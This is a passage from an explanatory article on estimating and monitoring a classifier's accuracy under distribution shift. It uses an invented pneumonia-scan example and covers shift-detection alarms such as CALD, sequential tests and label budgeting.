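The distance between the training data and new data can help estimate the loss of accuracy, but the estimate can be much worse for types of shift it wasn't fitted on. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between a network's stored batch-normalisation statistics and those re-estimated on corrupted ImageNet images. Within one type of corruption, a straight line from distance to accuracy was off by only 1–2 points on average. When they applied a line fitted on one type to others, the error rose to 5–15 points,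 usually in a consistent direction.

Garg and colleagues found a similar problem when they fitted a line to predict accuracy from the difference of confidences. They fitted it on familiar varieties in the BREEDS data and tested it on new ones. The line cut the estimation error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without using any labelled target data. A distance can therefore help to track a known problem, such as a lens that slowly gets dirtier, if the developers have labelled some earlier examples of it.

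### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Unlabelled data can fit several labelling rules, and the classifier's accuracy may differ under each. Suppose that 20% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, and that haze appears on 60% of scans with pneumonia and 10% of scans without it. Then 20% of all scans are hazy, and 60% of patients with hazy scans and 10% of those with clear scans have pneumonia. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever a scan is hazy is right 84% of the time.

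At the second hospital, half the scans are hazy. Two explanations fit this equally well:

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy scans | 50% | 50% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 35% | 80% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 75% | 66% |

Under covariate shift, a patient with a hazy scan still has a 60% chance of having pneumonia. Under label shift, 60% of pneumonia scans are still hazy, but far more patients have pneumonia. The scans, predictions and confidence scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can show which shift occurred. If the relationship between scans and diagnoses can change freely, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

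Garg and colleagues make no assumptions about the classifier and prove that the source data and target inputs determine its target accuracy only if they also determine the target labelling rule p(y|x). More unlabelled data do not help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they describe the inputs more precisely but cannot show which of the rules compatible with the data produced the labels.

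### Detecting harmful shift

Sometimes developers need only an alarm when accuracy has fallen too far. Tests for any change in the inputs make poor alarms, because many changes are harmless. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, express the fall in accuracy as an average over the source data. Under covariate shift, with e equal to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, it is:

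fall in accuracy = E_source[(w(x) − 1) e]

The fall in accuracy depends only on how the shift changes the frequency of inputs the model gets wrong. If a shift only changes the mix of inputs that the model gets right, accuracy stays the same however different the data look. In the invented example, mistakes on easy scans make up 3.6% of the validation data and mistakes on hard scans make up 4%. Easy scans are 0.556 times as common in the new data and hard scans are 5 times as common, so accuracy falls by (0.556 − 1) × 3.6 + (5 − 1) × 4 = 14.4 percentage points.

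Nguyen and colleagues built an alarm called CALD for tabular foundation models. These models learn from millions of synthetic tables, then take a user's labelled rows as context and predict new rows without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to predict a small set of labelled source rows correctly while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. These objectives conflict on familiar data, which keeps the loss on the labelled rows high, but they tend to conflict less on shifted data, so the loss falls further. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in about 95% of trial runs on source data.

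CALD was tested on 14 datasets in batches of 128 rows, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. With the model TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of harmful batches on six of the seven datasets with harmful shifts and 71% on the seventh. With the model TabPFN, it detected only 19% of harmful batches from the new hospital in Camelyon17.

Averaged over the seven harmless shifts, CALD with TabICL raised false alarms on 43% of batches. An alarm based on maximum softmax probability did so on 55% and detected harmful shifts about as well. On data about hospital readmission of diabetes patients, CALD with TabICL raised an alarm every time, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. The main results also used settings chosen using known shifted data, although a fixed setting gave similar average performance. The method does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

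*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that estimates which predictions are wrong and raises an alarm when the estimated errors become too frequent. The alarm threshold is calibrated to limit false alarms. The error estimates can be imperfect, but they must remain informative after the shift.

### What to monitor and when to pay for labels

For the invented classifier, the developers could track the weighted accuracy estimate, its effective sample size, the share of scans unlike any in the source data, and the share of pneumonia predictions. Mean confidence is also worth recording, but it barely changed when accuracy fell by 14 points. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a model may remain confident in wrong predictions when p(y|x) changes, so confidence should count as evidence of reliability only if the labelling rule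 is known to be stable.

Repeated checks need a method designed for them. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every week for a year, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that can use labels that arrive late. It raises an alarm only when the loss has grown by more than a chosen amount, and it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

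Estimating accuracy from a random sample of new data often takes fewer labels than expected. If 100 scans are labelled and the model gets 78% of them right, the margin of error is ±8 points, which is small enough to show that accuracy has fallen from 92.4%. About 250 labels would give an estimate as precise as the weighted estimate from 1,000 validation scans, and it would remain valid even if the labelling rule had changed.

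Unlabelled scans can sometimes make an accuracy estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. Prediction-powered inference starts with an estimate from all the unlabelled data and corrects it by the error measured on the labelled sample. If mean confidence is 91% on 10,000 scans, and confidence exceeds accuracy by 13 points on 200 labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 78%. This improves precision only if confidence helps to predict which answers are right, so it would barely improve the estimate for the invented classifier. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to labelled and unlabelled data with different input distributions. The extension matters if a hospital obtains labels mainly for the scans its failure detector withholds, because those are harder than average.

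The developers should pay for labels before the classifier goes into use at a new site, and again after a change of scanner, patient population or diagnostic standard. They should also do this when the estimators disagree or an estimate is too close to the required accuracy. For example, if the hospital requires 80% and ATC gives 83%, the classifier would fall short if that estimate were 4 points too high. For a rare disease, a random sample may contain too few cases, so the developers should label extra scans that are likely to show it and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.
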